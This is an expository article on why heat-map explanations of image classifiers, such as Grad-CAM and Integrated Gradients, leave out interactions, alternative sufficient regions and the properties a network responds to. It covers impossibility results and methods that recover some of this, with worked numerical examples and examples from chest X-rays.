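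None of these experiments recorded viewers' reasons for trusting a highlighted region, so the idea that they invent such reasons remains a hypothesis. A simpler possibility is that people follow the prediction and largely ignore the map. If viewers do invent reasons, a wrong answer should be more persuasive with a map than without one, but Jabbour's trial didn't find this. Clinicians who saw the biased model's maps did slightly better than those who saw only its predictions, and the confidence interval makes a loss of more than 2.7 points unlikely. Most of the harm in that trial came from the prediction itself. However, the maps marked bones or fat, and it is harder to invent a reason for those than for a patch of lung.

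In the chest X-ray experiment, people agreed faster with advice when a box highlighted part of the image. This is better evidence that highlighting can increase over-reliance, but the experiment compared boxes with another type of explanation, not with no explanation. Overall, there is stronger evidence that heat maps fail to protect people from a wrong answer than that they make it more convincing.

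Khan and colleagues suggest having users decide before they see the software's output, so that they don't anchor on it. This might help if viewers do fit their reasons to the answer. But participants in Rainey and colleagues' study gave a diagnosis first, and wrong feedback still lowered the students' accuracy from 59.0% to 49.4%.

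## What is lost when a network is summarised in one image?

The viewers in these experiments had to judge a network from one heat map per photograph or X-ray. They may have misread some of the heat maps, but a heat map also leaves out most of what one could compute about the network, and even a careful viewer can't recover that from the colours.

### From 150 million numbers to 49

Suppose a network sorts colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels into 1,000 classes. Each class score has a derivative for each of the 150,528 input values, so the first derivatives alone make 150,528,000 numbers.

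| What is kept | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Derivatives of all 1,000 class scores | 150,528,000 |
| Derivatives of one class score | 150,528 |
| One value per pixel | 50,176 |
| A 7-by-7 Grad-CAM grid | 49 |

Grad-CAM computes its grid from feature maps, not by shrinking the pixel map, so the last row compares only sizes. The grid has one number for every 3,072,000 derivatives.

This count partly exaggerates the loss, because many of the derivatives concern classes the viewer doesn't care about, and a pneumonia detector with one output and grey-scale input has only 50,176 derivatives. But the count is also too low in one respect, because first derivatives don't describe how input values act together. Describing pairs of values alone would take about 11.3 billion second derivatives per class. Even these would miss a lot in a ReLU network, because they are zero everywhere except at the creases between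 linear pieces.

These numbers also all describe a single input. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025), Günther, Szabados and colleagues studied how much such an explanation reveals about the rest of a function. They start with all the functions in a family that make the observed prediction, then keep only those that also have the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than the one they started with, and they measure complexity by how well a set's functions can fit random labels.

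By this definition, the gradient is not informative about differentiable functions in general. Any function that makes the right prediction can be altered very close to the input so that its gradient there matches the observed one, without changing its behaviour elsewhere. Knowing the gradient therefore rules out very little.

The result is less damaging if one already knows something about the network. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become informative if the function is known to have small gradients and low curvature, or if the explanation is guaranteed to hold throughout a neighbourhood of the input. They study tabular data and leave the consequences for images to future work.

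### Three rules behind one map

A heat map gives each region a single number, so it can't show how regions work together. Suppose x1 and x2 measure the haze in the left and right lung, and both equal 1. The table gives three rules a network might have learned, with the credits Integrated Gradients assigns to x1 and x2 under each rule, using a baseline of (0, 0).

| Rule | Score | Score at (1, 1) | Credits | Score without x1 |
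|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | x1·x2 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| Each adds half | (x1 + x2)/2 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Either suffices | x1 + x2 − x1·x2 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |

On the path from the baseline to the image, both inputs equal α. The gradient for x1 is α under the first rule, 0.5 under the second and 1 − α under the third. Each gradient averages 0.5 along the path, so the three maps are identical. The cost-sharing method that switches inputs on one at a time also gives (0.5, 0.5) for all three rules. But if a badly exposed film hid the left lung, the first network's score would fall to zero, while the third's would stay the same.

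An occlusion map does better here if the viewer sees the raw numbers, because covering either lung lowers the score by 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on the rule. But rescaling makes the first two maps identical and leaves the third blank.

Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that Integrated Gradients does not address interactions between inputs or the logic the network uses. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) extends the method to pairs of inputs. Its version, Integrated Hessians, applies Integrated Gradients again to the credit each input received. This divides the credit for x1 into a part due to x1 alone and a part due to its interaction with x2. The table shows the result for the three rules and for a fourth, x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2, which gives a high score only if exactly one lung is hazy.

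| Rule | Part due to x1 | Part due to interaction | Total credit for x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Each adds half | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either suffices | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Exactly one | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The ordinary heat map shows only the last column. Under the fourth rule, it is blank whether both lungs are hazy or both are clear. Janizek and colleagues use this type of rule to show that Integrated Gradients can give the same explanation for two quite different cases.

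The first two columns need careful reading as well. Under "both needed", x1 alone does nothing for the score, but Integrated Hessians still assigns 0.25 to it. A more direct measure of the interaction is

S(both) − S(x1 alone) − S(x2 alone) + S(neither)

which is 1 for "both needed", 0 for "each adds half" and −1 for "either suffices". It takes four runs of the network.

The main obstacle is the number of pairs. An image of 50,176 pixels has about 1.26 billion, while the timing test by Janizek and colleagues went up to 500 inputs. They also have to replace each ReLU with softplus to get usable second derivatives, which changes the network slightly. Pairs may also not be enough, and *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) extends attribution to groups of three by applying the attribution step a third time, which multiplies the number of terms again.

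*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) makes the problem manageable for photographs by searching for a few groups of interacting pixels. The program divides the photograph into segments and starts each group from the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients credit in a segment. It then adds pixels whose second derivative with that pixel exceeds a threshold. It finds five groups this way and gives each group one score.

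Mehrotra and colleagues report sparser and more faithful maps than earlier interaction methods produce. However, with a positive threshold, the rule as they state it would skip pairs in which either member suffices, because their second derivative is negative. The program also combines the five groups into one saliency map, so a viewer who sees only that map still can't tell whether the groups are alternatives or all necessary.

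### Several sufficient regions in one photograph

Real networks can often classify an image from more than one set of evidence. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided photographs into 49 patches, the resolution of a typical Grad-CAM map, and searched for minimal sufficient sets, the smallest groups of patches that keep at least 90% of the class probability when the rest of the image is blank or heavily blurred.

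For 80% of 50,000 photographs, ten patches or fewer were enough for one network to classify the image. In a picture of a goldfinch, three different regions each produce a confident "goldfinch" classification, but a single saliency map doesn't show that any one of them is enough. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) similarly reports that in some images a small patch is enough to identify the object, but removing it doesn't lower the network's confidence.

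Jiang, Khorram and Li compared several kinds of network in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022). They took the minimal sufficient sets for each of 5,000 photographs, removed patches one at a time, and counted the smaller sets that still kept at least half of the probability the network assigned with the full image. A high count means that the network's confidence falls gradually as patches are removed, roughly as under "each adds half".

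| Network | Smaller sets per image |
|---|---|
| ResNet50 (convolutional) | 297 |
| VGG19 (convolutional) | 330 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S trained to imitate a convolutional network | 468 |
| ConvNeXt-T (newer convolutional) | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 7,268 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that traditional convolutional networks tend to rely on any one of several small combinations of image parts, while transformers and ConvNeXt build their confidence from many parts together. They attribute much of the difference to how the networks normalise their activations, not to attention. The evidence for the first claim is weaker for the older networks, because ResNet50 and VGG19 had only about 7 of these combinations, called minimal sufficient sets, per image, compared with 9 for the transformer Swin-T. Newer versions of ResNet50 had 10 to 11. All these counts depend on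 how the networks respond to photographs that are mostly blurred.

Two networks with similar heat maps could therefore react very differently when something hides part of the object. To show this, Shitole and colleagues draw a graph of patch combinations, with the network's confidence in each. In a study, they showed 100 participants two partly covered versions of a photograph and asked which the network would classify more confidently. Participants who had the graph answered significantly more questions correctly than those who had a saliency map. The graph takes longer to read than a heat map and shows only some of the combinations.

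### Where, but not what

A patch highlighted on a heat map may have affected the classification because of its shape, texture, colour or something missing from it, and the map doesn't show which. Suppose a patch of the image has two pixels with brightnesses of 0.8 and 0.2. One network scores the patch by its total brightness, 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, and another by the scaled contrast between the pixels, (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 1. A coarse map with one cell for the patch gives it a value of 1 in both cases.

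Editing the patch shows that the two networks respond differently. Brightening both pixels by 0.1 raises the first score to 1.2 and leaves the second at 1. Smoothing both pixels to 0.5 leaves the first at 1 and lowers the second to 0. A signed map with a value for each pixel would also show a difference in this example. But a map of a photograph would have thousands of signed values, and it would be hard to tell from them which property the network had responded to.

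The problem also arises with data other than photographs. *Signal or noise?* examines heat maps for electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity as a wavy line. If a map highlights the T-wave, a bump near the end of each heartbeat, the network may have used the bump's height, shape or timing, which can mean different things to a cardiologist.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a photograph of a dog with two maps, one of the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and one of the evidence that it is a transverse flute. A viewer who saw only the husky map might find it convincing because it marks the dog, but the map for the absurd answer looks essentially the same.

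The example doesn't prove that either map is false. The dog's face could affect both scores, perhaps by raising one and lowering the other, and a map without signs would colour it in both cases. The example is also a single picture chosen to make a point, but it shows that a good-looking map for the right class establishes little. Rudin criticises researchers for showing only such maps. Displaying the map for a wrong class next to it takes one more backward pass.

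Rudin argues more broadly that an explanation can't match a complicated model perfectly, because if it did, the explanation could replace the model. She proposes building models simple enough to understand directly. That would restore much of what a heat map leaves out, but *Explainable AI needs formalization* objects that simple models have some of the same problems. Even in a model with two weights, a large weight may belong to a suppressor, an input that only cancels noise.

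### What a credit can't settle

Some questions about a network's behaviour can't be answered reliably from certain attributions, however carefully one reads them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the credit it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.

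Suppose a model has a single input, with a value of 0.5 and a baseline of 0, and the user wants to know whether a small increase in the input would raise the score. Because there is only one input, completeness alone determines its credit, which is the score at 0.5 minus the score at 0. The score of each model in the table changes linearly between the values shown.

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 0.4 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.6 | Credit |
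|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 |

Models A and B get the same credit, but increasing the input raises A's score and lowers B's. A and C behave identically for inputs from 0.4 to 0.6 but get different credits, because they differ at the baseline. A positive credit therefore doesn't imply that increasing the input would raise the score, and an input with zero credit can still affect it.

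The theorem extends this to many inputs under two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about. A black baseline usually meets this condition when the question concerns small changes to a bright pixel. Second, the family of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and still take any chosen value at the baseline. ReLU networks of reasonable size are rich enough.

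Under these assumptions, suppose a rule uses the credits to tell whether the score rises or falls when one input increases slightly. It can't guarantee better results than a weighted coin toss that ignores the network. If the rule is guaranteed to recognise a rising score with a probability of 70%, its guaranteed probability of recognising a falling one is at most 30%. The same limit applies to any other two ways the score might respond to small changes in that input.

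The guarantee has to hold for every model in the family, and a trained network may be much better behaved than the worst of them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks, ten for each of three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs). They checked whether attributions could predict what happened when they changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range. Integrated Gradients, SHAP and two simpler methods, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, were all close to guessing. On tabular data, the simpler methods sometimes did much better than guessing.

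The image experiment is hard to apply to ordinary heat maps because few viewers ask whether one pixel should be slightly brighter, and a single pixel's effect may be too small for any method to predict. The theorem also extends to groups of pixels, so it is a stronger argument than the experiment against using credits to predict the effect of editing a region.

The theorem leaves several uses of attribution unaffected. Complete and linear methods describe linear models correctly, because such models aren't rich enough to meet the second assumption. The plain gradient can reliably show whether a sufficiently small change to an input matters, as it does for all three models in the table. The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM, which is neither complete nor defined on pixels, but that is no evidence that Grad-CAM answers such questions better. The credits still account correctly for the total difference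 between the image's score and the baseline's, but they fail when a user takes them as an answer to another question.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when two inputs carry nearly the same information and play symmetrical roles, every model that ranks one first has an equally accurate counterpart that ranks the other first. If two lungs are equally hazy, retraining the network could change which one the map ranks higher. Each map may be right about its own network, but neither shows that one lung is better evidence than the other. *Signal or noise?* found a correlation of only 0.52 between the maps of networks trained on the same electrocardiograms from different random starting points.

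### Naming the question and testing it

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first define exactly what they want to know, then run the network on inputs that answer it. Suppose someone wants to know whether changing an input within a range of width δ can change the score by at least ε. If the score can't change faster than L times the change in the input, n randomly chosen tests detect such an effect with a probability of at least

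1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this gives 89% for ten tests and 99% for twenty. The method never gives a false positive.

The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs that can change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of cases in which a 5% change to the pixels moves the output by more than 1%. The test needs this many runs because it covers every combination of small changes. Testing the effect of replacing the watermark with one piece of background takes a single extra run, but the result holds only for that replacement.

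*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* runs such tests on a large scale. An image-editing network removed a finding from the region that experts had marked on an X-ray, and the study kept the cases in which the model's answer changed. The network then edited the rest of the X-ray, and the study kept only the cases in which the answer stayed the same. That left 3,940 cases, across six models, in which the marked region was known to matter. None of the 11 existing attribution methods tested identified that region reliably.

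Their own method, MedFocus, is narrower in scope. It hides each of 11 named parts of the chest, such as the outline of the heart, and records how much less probable the model's original answer becomes. It also hides preset groups, such as both lungs together, so it can detect some cases where either part alone would suffice for the answer. On one of the three datasets, its boxes overlapped with the experts' boxes by an average of 54%, compared with 39% for the best existing method. On another, the figures were only slightly apart, at 14.9% and 13.6%. A named region is easier to discuss with a doctor than a coloured blob, but the doctor still can't tell from the name what in that region the model responded to.

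Users who rely on an attribution need to know what it explains. The questions "Why husky?" and "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" call for different maps, as Elisha and colleagues point out. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace the differences between methods to five choices: what quantity to explain, what reference to compare it with, what path to follow between the two, how to alter the input, and what total the credits must add up to. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices. A completed checklist lets a reader recognise when two maps explain different things, though it doesn't make either map more informative.

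### Ways to recover some of the loss

Sorting many maps into groups restores some information about how a network behaves across images. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the padding shortcut in the aeroplane pictures this way, using a method called spectral relevance analysis. A program computes a map for every image of a class, measures how similar the maps are, and groups similar ones together. A person can then inspect a few groups instead of thousands of maps, but still has to work out what each group has in common. The method needs a large set of images, and any errors in the maps carry over into the analysis. It works best for cues in a constant position, such as padding, and may miss cues that cover the whole image, such as a scanner's grain.

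Concept vectors are meant to show what the network responded to. The user collects images with a property, such as stripes, and images without it, and records the activations of one layer for both sets. A simple classifier then finds the direction in which the activations differ. The derivative of the class score along that direction shows whether more "stripiness" would raise the score for "zebra". The result is expressed in words the user chose, but the user has to think of the property beforehand and find suitable examples. If all the striped examples also show grass, the vector may partly stand for grass. Concept methods were among those that failed to reveal unsuspected cues in the tests by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues.

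Another approach is to draw a separate relevance map for each internal feature instead of adding them together. In the earlier class activation mapping example, this would give one map with a value of 4 where the lung is hazy and another with −2 at the outline of the diaphragm. The user can find out what a feature responds to by looking at the images or patches that activate it most. The method therefore shows a place and a likely property, and it keeps the evidence against the class. However, it produces many maps. A network of CheXNet's design has 1,024 feature maps of 49 cells in its last layer, which makes 50,176 numbers, as many as the X-ray has pixels. A program can show only the strongest few maps. Even then, a single filter may respond to several unrelated patterns, so the viewer's label for it can be wrong.

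A counterfactual image shows how the picture would have to change for the network to give another answer. If a program turns "pneumonia" into "healthy" by removing a faint haze, the viewer sees what changed as well as where. A second network has to produce the image, and it may introduce its own errors or change several things at once, as with the redrawn COVID-19 X-rays. Usually many images would change the answer, and the viewer sees only one of them. Günther and colleagues prove that counterfactuals, like gradients, are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, though they become informative if the function's rate of change has a known limit. *Explainable AI needs formalization* adds that a counterfactual may alter a suppressor, which changes the network's output but has no connection with the disease.

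Tracing a network's circuits can reveal the rule it uses to combine evidence. Researchers identify internal features, follow the weights between them, and switch parts off to check that the output changes as expected. For example, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, while 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) gives 1 if either is. Integrated Gradients assigns (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, but the weights and constants show which rule the network follows. Tracing circuits in a large network takes a lot of work, and a circuit usually accounts for only part of the network's behaviour on a chosen set of images. Redundancy is also a problem, because switching off one of two parts that do the same job may leave the output unchanged.
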